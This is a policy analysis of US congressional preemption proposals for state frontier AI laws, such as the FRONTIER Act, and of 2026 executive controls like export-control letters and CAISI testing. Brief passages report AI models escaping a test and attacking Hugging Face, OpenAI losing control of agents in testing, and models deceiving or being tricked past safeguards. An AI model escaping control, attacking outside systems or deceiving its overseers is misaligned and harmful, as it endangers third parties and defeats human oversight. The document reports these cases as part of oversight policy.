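In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use.

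The moratorium would have affected far more than frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) found that it threatened state laws on children's online safety, consumer protection and government use of AI, as well as transparency rules for developers. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, concluded that both the House and Senate versions would have blocked most AI laws in any state they applied to.

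Supporters used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A budget bill has to concern federal money, so the Senate turned the ban into a condition on broadband funding. A state could avoid the condition by refusing the funds.

Neither version created safety duties for developers. Under the House version, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035, and no federal official would have received the reports the law requires instead. In a May 2025 letter to Congress, a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general argued that Congress should not take away state protections when it had none of its own.

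Negotiators offered to cut the moratorium to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Fewer senators opposed preemption than voted for removal. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost.

### The 2025 defence bill

In November 2025, Trump publicly urged Congress to try again. Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an obvious choice because Congress passes this defence bill every year. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the NDAA.

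Adams (2025), in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, reported on 2 December that the clause's precise wording was still unknown, although Congress expected to release the full bill two days later. The clause might have covered only model development, or it might have covered state laws protecting children from chatbots. This made it hard for anyone who cared about a particular state law to support the plan.

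Many of the objections came from Republicans. The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, reported that Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed the measure, along with some Republican members of Congress. More than 200 state legislators also wrote to Congress to oppose it. Democrats also objected to attaching it to the defense bill. "I don't see the nexus between that issue and the defense bill," Senator Mark Kelly told Courier Newsroom.

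Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* reports that Republican leaders dropped the idea in early December. Congress passed a defence bill with many AI provisions, but none preempted state AI laws. Trump signed the order against those laws the same month.

### The White House framework of March 2026

The December order had told the president's advisers to draft a bill, but on 20 March 2026 the White House instead published a list of recommendations for Congress. It asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burdened AI. It also argued that states should not regulate the development of AI models at all, because model development was an interstate matter with consequences for national security.

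The White House would have let states keep general laws against fraud and harm to children, their zoning powers over data centres, and rules for their own use of AI. It set no expiry date for preemption and advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules.

These recommendations covered a narrower subject than the 2025 moratorium but kept its main defect. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all regulate developers, so Congress would have had to displace most of the duties they impose. The White House did not ask Congress to replace those duties with federal requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports or audits.

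### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, which let them collect comments before formally introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported its release. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join.

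Much of the draft concerns other subjects, such as AI education, layoffs and sharing information about cyber threats. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the frontier requirements would not apply to most companies that only use AI in their daily operations.

The frontier part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) follows SB 53 closely. It has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations for compute and $500 million in revenue for large developers. However, it would exempt companies with revenue of $50 million or less from all frontier duties, however powerful their models. The state laws require even these companies to report critical safety incidents.

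A large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework covering much the same topics as California's. But the Commerce Department could set thresholds and methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, so a company would have less freedom to decide what to commit to in its framework. All frontier developers above the $50 million threshold would publish a report when they released a new model.

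The draft's list of critical safety incidents is broader than the states' in most respects. It covers three events, none of which has to hurt anyone:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft
- a failure of the measures meant to reduce a model's risks
- loss of control of a model

The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified as a loss of control if the models involved had passed the compute threshold. OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and the draft could have required a report each time. The item on failed safeguards may be too broad. Its literal wording covers any case in which a user tricks a model into answering a forbidden question, so officials could receive thousands of trivial reports unless the Commerce Department narrowed it. The draft also omits deception by a model,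 though such deception might count as a failed safeguard.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, as in California, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. A state attorney general could choose to receive them too.

The draft would set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and count each day as a new violation. If Stonebrook, the hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue, published its framework 30 days late, it could owe $30 million. California could probably seek only $1 million for the same delay. The draft would also let the federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general ask a court to order compliance, which SB 53 does not do.

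But state attorneys general would have to wait if the federal attorney general sued the same company over the same violation. They could resume their own case only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. A federal administration that disliked the law could therefore sue, settle cheaply and perhaps prevent a state from seeking more.

The draft restricts false statements less than SB 53 does. It prohibits only statements that a company knows to be inaccurate or misleading, and only in its report on a model. It would not prohibit a misleading claim about catastrophic risk made in an interview.

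#### Auditors who judge safety

The draft goes furthest beyond the state laws in its audit rules. Every six months, a large developer would need a review by an independent verification organisation licensed by CAISI. This auditor would check whether the company has kept its promises, as the Illinois auditor does, and would also decide whether those promises and the precautions behind them were good enough.

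The draft calls the standard "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose an auditor expected a model to produce $50 billion of benefits and saw a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would cause $10 trillion of damage. On a simple calculation, the expected damage would be $10 billion:

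0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The model would pass, because $50 billion is more than $10 billion. Many people would still object to a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a disaster, especially if the company and its customers received most of the benefits while everyone shared the risk. Nobody can estimate either number reliably, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

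A bad result would not automatically stop a release. The auditor would recommend corrections, the company would tell CAISI what it planned to do, and the auditor would give an opinion on whether that was enough. If new information undermined an earlier finding that a model was acceptable, the auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI. The draft penalises a company for refusing to hire an auditor, withholding access or misreporting the result, but not for failing the safety test. CAISI could, however, write rules on when a company must correct a problem.

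Licensing would help solve the problem of auditor independence that Illinois left open. CAISI could examine an auditor's funding and staff, and would have to revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence. But the draft also requires CAISI to revoke an auditor's licence if models it has verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, even if the auditor warned the company. Cautious auditors might therefore refuse the most dangerous clients, which most need scrutiny.

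The draft shields licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This might encourage firms to enter a new and risky market, but it also removes a reason for them to be careful. The public would also see less than under Illinois law, which requires each company to publish a redacted copy of its own audit report. Under the draft, audit reports would be exempt from public records requests, and CAISI would publish only summaries of industry-wide findings.

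#### A larger role for CAISI

The draft would establish CAISI by statute and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. CAISI could collect fees from auditors and large developers, and pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants earn. It would still develop voluntary standards and test models, but it would also license auditors and review their reports, which would give it some of the powers of a regulator.

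The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, so the centre would have little independence from the president. The draft may also contradict itself. It bars governments from using information shared with CAISI under its listed functions to regulate the company concerned, but those functions include reviewing audits and referring violations to the attorney general. A developer could argue that CAISI was barred from using an audit to enforce the law, which would defeat much of the audit's purpose.

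#### Three years of preemption

Under the draft, no state could adopt, keep or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States would keep generally applicable laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and rules for activities during or after a model's release. They could also use the enforcement powers the draft gives them.

The boundary between development and release could cause years of litigation. A California transparency report is due when a company releases a model, so the state could argue that the duty regulates release. A safety framework covers testing and security before release, and would be harder to protect from preemption. An explanatory document from Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state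 laws* (2026) notes that the bill itself does not distinguish federalizing state laws from preempting them.

According to the same document, the draft would override California's AB 2013, the training data law that xAI has challenged in court. If enacted, it would give xAI the relief that a trial judge refused. It is less clear whether the draft would override state chatbot laws. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that a rule on how a company offers a chatbot to the public would be easier to preserve than one requiring changes to the model's training.

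The dates in the draft would also leave a gap. It gives no later starting date for preemption, so the clause would presumably take effect on enactment. Most of the federal duties would take longer. If the draft became law on 1 March 2027, the timetable would be:

- **1 March 2027:** States can no longer enforce the laws it overrides.
- **By 28 August 2027:** CAISI opens its system for incident reports.
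- **By 1 March 2028:** Large developers publish federal safety frameworks and hire their first licensed auditors.
- **1 March 2030:** The preemption clause, the transparency duties, the audit duties and CAISI's mandate all expire unless Congress renews them.

Large developers could therefore go a year without an enforceable safety framework, and the federal one would then apply to them for only two years. The shared expiry date helps the states, because if Congress let the federal duties lapse, preemption would also end and a state could immediately revive its own law.

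The whistleblower section has no expiry date. It would protect current and former employees and contractors throughout a company if they reported what they reasonably believed to be a violation of federal law on AI. This is wider than California's protection for safety staff, but it would not cover an employee who warned about a danger that involved no violation of federal law. There would also be fewer violations to report once the transparency duties expired.

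### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which leaves out the education, workforce and research programmes. They introduced it on 23 July 2026 and said they had developed it as part of the larger proposal (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

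The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would preempt state law on three subjects, all limited to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them, and which incidents they report to governments. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the preemption targets.

Unlike the June draft, the bill has no expiry date, so states would lose control of these three subjects until Congress changed the law. The bill also has the same timing problem, because preemption would start immediately while the federal framework and compliance audit would begin about a year later.

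The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that SB 53 is not new, since it took effect in January 2026. But the sponsors' summary suggests that the bill would cover SB 53, and the word "enforce" would add little if the bill barred only future laws, which states could not adopt anyway. A court would therefore probably side with the companies. Congress could settle the question by deleting "new".

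Because the clause covers a narrow list of subjects, it would stop a state from requiring a company to publish its test results, but it does not mention limits on computing power, bans on dangerous releases or emergency shutdowns. California's proposed computing limit, SB 27, therefore appears to fall outside the clause, whereas the June draft would have blocked it as a rule on development. A court might still find that a particular limit obstructed the federal scheme, but companies that wanted a single rulebook would have reason to worry. AB 2013 would probably survive as well, because it concerns copyright and personal data more than catastrophic risk.

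The bill also changes which companies carry which duties. It measures revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations. They publish release reports and report incidents, whatever their revenue.
- **Large frontier developers** have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. They also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit and register with the government.
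- **Very large frontier developers** have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A licensed organisation must also assess, at least every six months, whether their precautions are adequate.

Counting spending would cover companies that spend heavily before they earn much. Fernhill, the hypothetical developer with $300 million in revenue, is exempt from the main state duties, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a safety framework if it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. Stonebrook would also count as large if it had spent that much, but it would face the reviews of adequacy only if it had spent ten times that amount.

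A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system in place of CAISI. This official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. That could become a serious weakness because, as algorithms improve, a dangerous model might fall below the compute threshold, and only Congress could bring it back under the law.

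Several provisions correct problems in the June draft. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident. Deception by a model would again count as an incident, and the vague item on failed safeguards has been removed. Theft of a model's weights would remain reportable even if it hurt nobody. Auditors could keep their licences if they had identified a danger and the company had ignored them. Reviews of adequacy would begin only after the government had licensed an organisation able to do them. Companies would have to publish redacted audit and assessment reports, as Illinois will require for its audits.

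#### Power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three state frontier laws gives officials this power.

The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, without notice if the danger was urgent enough. The company could demand a hearing within the department, but could not ordinarily challenge the order in court until it became final. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger persisted. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

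The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition is loose, because a catastrophic risk is only the possibility of a disaster. A secretary could claim that such a risk was already present even if the disaster was years away. The secretary would have to give written reasons, and a court could review the order, which would limit this power, but a company might lose months of work before a judge looked at the order.

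The section would also bar enforcement of any other federal action, including by the president, that limits a frontier model based substantially on a claim of imminent catastrophic risk.

### What would happen to the state duties

The table shows the likely effect of each proposal on duties in the state frontier laws. "Vanish" means Congress would remove a duty without creating a federal equivalent. The table omits the 2025 defence-bill proposal because its sponsors never settled on a public text.

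| State duty | Moratorium, 2025 | White House framework, March 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Vanish | Vanish | Replaced after up to a year | Replaced after about a year, with federal minimum requirements |
| Release report | Vanish | Probably vanish | Replaced, though the state duty might survive too | Replaced |
| Incident report | Vanish | Probably vanish | Replaced, with a 15-day deadline | Replaced, with a 72-hour deadline |
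| Outside audit | Vanish | Vanish | Replaced by a stricter review every six months | Replaced by a yearly audit, with a stricter review for very large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | AI-specific rules probably vanish | Unclear | Probably replaced by federal protection | Probably survive, with no federal equivalent |

Under the Senate version, the moratorium would have affected only participating states. In the last column, state whistleblower rules probably survive because the FRONTIER Act preempts state rules on developers' reports and does not address retaliation against employees. That would not help employees in states without such rules.

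### Rival bills in the Senate

In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican whose amendment removed the 2025 moratorium, has since proposed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum lists among the attempts at a national framework. In 2025 she objected mainly that the moratorium would leave children and performers unprotected. Her change of course shows that some opponents will accept preemption if they get enough in return.

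In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced AI models. Their bill does not include a general ban on state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz has proposed letting AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations, which would not by themselves affect state law.

Congress has found it easier to write narrower bills. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), for example, lists a bill against digital impersonation, and the Future of Privacy Forum counts five major federal proposals on chatbots. Impersonation has a clear victim, and banning it requires no decision about who should regulate frontier developers.

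### Why none has passed

Outside a budget bill, preemption needs support from both parties. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* said before the 2026 elections that Republicans would need the votes of seven Democratic senators to end debate. Those senators were unlikely to support a bill without federal duties, but adding strong duties risked losing the White House's support.

Democrats disagreed about whether the Obernolte–Trahan draft offered enough. The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy criticised the draft in a statement quoted by McGuireWoods. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in a statement reported by Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support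 a ban on state laws.

Carson's objection is stronger for the future than for the present. The draft's audits are stricter than anything the three states now require, so companies would have to do more about catastrophic risk once the federal duties began. But the draft would bar states from responding to a new danger in model development for three years, and Congress has been slow to update technology laws. The FRONTIER Act would make this restriction permanent for disclosure, audits and incident reports.

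Many Republicans distrust preemption for a different reason. Governors such as DeSantis and Sanders want to keep their own power to regulate AI, particularly to protect children. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by exempting laws that protect minors, but a governor who objects to federal control on principle would still oppose it.

The White House, by contrast, had been sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but found opposition among industry, civil society and labour groups. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted that many observers doubted it would get out of committee.

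Dropping the workforce sections from the FRONTIER Act removed some of these disputes, but also some reasons to vote for the bill. Its sponsors still had to persuade one side to accept federal audits and the other to give up state laws.

The House sent the FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, to two committees on the day of its introduction, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act had received no known floor vote.

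The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 was another opportunity to preempt state AI laws, but no preemption clause is publicly known to have made it into the bill. LawAI describes provisions in the committee versions on autonomous weapons and the military's purchase of AI, neither of which would displace a state frontier law.

### After the midterms

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both the House and the Senate from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Smith also reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the vote, which seems to have been a response to that possibility, though other worries may have contributed.

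Unfinished bills expire when the old Congress ends on 3 January, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to introduce the FRONTIER Act again. Democratic leaders will then decide which bills get a floor vote. A moratorium without federal duties has little chance of getting one, because it failed even when Republicans controlled both chambers.

Democrats will probably ask for stronger federal duties and less preemption. The Center for American Progress, whose views often influence the party, has called for a federal floor that would ban the most dangerous uses of AI and let states go further. A compromise might keep the FRONTIER Act's audits but restore the three-year limit on preemption, or delay preemption until the federal duties begin. Either change would address a specific objection while keeping the goal of a single set of rules.

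To pass such a bill, Democrats would need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. The president can block a federal floor much as Democrats have blocked a moratorium. If neither side gives way, the state duties stay in force.

The states also benefit from delay. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets. Large developers will then be filing reports in three states, and a bill that removed those duties would deprive officials of information they had already begun to receive.

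## Federal controls on frontier models outside any AI statute

Congress has not put any federal agency in charge of frontier models, but the Trump administration has imposed controls on their developers. In 2026 it tested models before release, made Anthropic withdraw two models, persuaded OpenAI to delay a third, and demanded documents about safety incidents. It relied on export-control law, consumer-protection law and the companies' consent.

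### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examines models before release under agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, under President Biden, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Their agreements provide for pre-release evaluations and research on AI security, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

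CAISI tests models for national security risks, such as hacking ability or help with biological and chemical weapons. According to HPCwire, it can test in classified settings and keep testing after a model's release. Developers also agreed to supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. These versions matter because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and a user who gets past the refusal could use that ability.

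CAISI has no power over these companies beyond the agreements. No statute requires a developer to sign one, and the bills that would establish CAISI by law have not passed. CAISI cannot fine a company or block a release. It sees more than California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives a developer's summary of its own risk assessment and never gets access to the model, but the public has no right to see CAISI's results.

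### The June 2026 order

Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities led the White House to want more than occasional tests. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Two law firms' summaries, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, describe this procedure:

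1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building passes the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
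4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the order calls for protecting the developer's confidential information and intellectual property during government access.

The state laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, whereas the order applies to models with a certain level of hacking ability. The order can therefore cover a small, specialised model, the kind Newsom feared SB 1047 would miss, but not a model whose only unusual skill is designing pathogens. A developer can estimate its training compute itself, but it needs officials to tell it how a model scores on a classified benchmark.

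The order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and a developer that ignored it would break no law. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House post that denied the government was overseeing models and said such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

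On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter.

Export-control rules normally list the goods and technologies that need a licence. The Commerce Department can use an is-informed letter to require one company to get a licence for something not listed. It does not have to publish the letter or invite comments first, and the company must obey as soon as it receives it. Wilful violations of export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison, while the heaviest sanction in SB 53 is a civil penalty of $1 million per violation.

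Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as a "deemed export". Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to access to them.

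The letter restricted foreign access and would still have let Americans use the models. But an online service cannot easily establish every customer's nationality, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, late that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The government did not publish its reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

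Before the end of June the department let Anthropic release the models to specified trusted partners. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to safeguards Anthropic had added, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials. Other developers therefore could not learn from the case how to avoid a similar letter.

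The silence also allowed suspicion about the government's motives. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the export controls were another way to punish the company. The government's willingness to lift them once Anthropic added safeguards suggests a real security concern, but outsiders cannot test either explanation without seeing the letter and the evidence behind it.

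### The request to OpenAI

Less than two weeks later, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

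OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it instead gave the model to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff officials would approve each customer individually during the preview. The administration approved a wider launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

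No official is known to have cited a law that required OpenAI to wait. The June order did not require it, and the framework the order called for was not due until 1 August, so OpenAI was following a procedure that officials were still writing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI also said such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer systems.

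The delay gave officials control over who received the model but little control over how OpenAI used it internally. Two weeks after officials cleared GPT-5.6, OpenAI disclosed that the model's most powerful version, Sol, and an unreleased model had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

After a summer of incidents involving AI agents, the FTC, which enforces consumer law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed.

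On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Curi's reporting. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to question executives. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

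The legal basis for the investigation is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The commission also cites Section 5 in its proposed statement on AI accuracy. The investigation can cover incidents that do not meet the states' definition of a critical safety incident. For example, the FTC could ask about the Hugging Face attack even though California decided that OpenAI did not have to report it.

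A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can order the company to change its practices and seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

State disclosure duties could help the FTC bring deception cases. If Stonebrook, the hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue, published a safety framework and did not follow it, California could sue over that failure, and the FTC might treat the framework as a deceptive claim. The FTC would still have to show that the claim mattered to ordinary customers, few of whom read safety frameworks.

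### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

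Trump said the force would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The announcement gave the force no new power over developers, but the force could influence how agencies use their existing powers. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead it suggests the White House sees frontier AI mainly as a security matter.

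### A licence in all but name?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that these interventions amount to a licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), he points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner argues at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now decides what standard the most powerful models must meet, who may have them early and when they may go on sale, as a licensing authority would. No single step created a licence, but the action against Anthropic showed other companies what could happen if they refused a request. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to wait for approval.

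Conner worries mainly that a president could abuse secret rules by giving early access to one political party's organisation and denying it to the other, or by holding back a company's model while a favoured rival released its own. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and asks Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

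Conner's view has support beyond the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already argued in June that the order was really setting up involuntary approval, and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

An analysis in Just Security stresses that the order does not create a licence and could not have done so without a statute. Courts would quickly block an agency that tried to require permits on the order's authority alone. Under a true licensing system, a company breaks the law if it sells without permission, whereas an American developer may release a model unless the government intervenes. The Commerce Department is known to have intervened against only one company, and it withdrew the action after 18 days.

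Some supporters of regulation think the order is too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, praised it as a framework for a workable system but criticised it for leaving participation voluntary. If a model can break into the computer systems of hospitals or power stations, officials have good reason to ask its developer to delay its release while they warn the likely targets.

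The legal reply is right about the June order but applies less to export controls, which rest on a statute. The government can therefore stop a release without the order. If Stonebrook finished a model that was unusually good at hacking, it could release the model without telling the government, but it would risk receiving a letter like Anthropic's a few days later, after customers had begun to depend on the product. Most companies would ask the government first to avoid that risk.

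The government also appears to have continued approving customers after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. Federal records mention messages to AI companies, dated as late as 17 September, that named partners cleared for early access to a covered model. "De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how the government has treated some models with strong hacking abilities, but it is unclear whether the term applies to every leading model. The best test would be a case in which a developer released a covered model without consulting the government, but no such case is publicly known.

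### Compared with the state duties

The table compares the federal controls with the state frontier laws. It leaves out the Super Intelligence Force, which has no known rules for developers.

| Control | Who learns what | Known in advance? | Can it stop a release? | Can a company appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI tests the model; the public has no right to the results | Yes, to companies that sign | No | Little to appeal, since signing is voluntary |
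| Framework under the June 2026 order | Agencies can examine the model before release | Only to those who have seen the framework | Not by legal force | No published procedure |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Officials previewed the model and approved its first customers | No | Yes, if the company agrees | No formal decision to appeal |
| Export-control letter | Officials did not publish the letter or their evidence | No | Yes | Inside the department, with limited access to courts |
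| FTC demands | The commission receives internal documents | Section 5 is public, but its application to AI safety is new | Not by themselves | Yes, to the commission and the courts |
| State frontier laws | The public sees frameworks and release reports; state offices receive confidential reports | Yes | No | Yes, because the attorney general has to sue |

The state laws give the public far more information than the federal controls do. Anyone can read Stonebrook's safety framework and compare it with what the company does. The federal controls let officials test the model, which gives them better information about the model itself, but everyone else depends on what the company or the government chooses to announce.

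The state duties are also more predictable. Stonebrook can read SB 53 today and plan for a release next year, but it cannot look up the federal threshold for a covered model or how the Commerce Department decides that a model is too dangerous for foreigners. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this approach a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without clear rules. The approach contrasts with Trump's complaint, in his December 2025 order, that differing state rules make compliance harder.

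The main advantage of the federal controls is that they let officials stop a dangerous release, which none of the three state laws does. If a developer's own assessment found that a model could shut down the electricity grid, California could only require the company to publish a summary of the result. The Commerce Department could force the model offline the same day. But export controls address foreign access, and they stopped Fable 5 in the United States only because Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality. A developer that could verify nationality might keep selling to Americans, including criminals.

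A company has weaker protection against a mistaken export-control order than against a state penalty. California's attorney general has to prove a violation of SB 53 in court before the company pays, while the Commerce Department can issue an order without first going to court. The department's rules generally let a company appeal to the under secretary for industry and security, but that official reports to Lutnick, who signed the Anthropic letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also limits the grounds for challenging most such decisions in court by exempting them from the Administrative Procedure Act.

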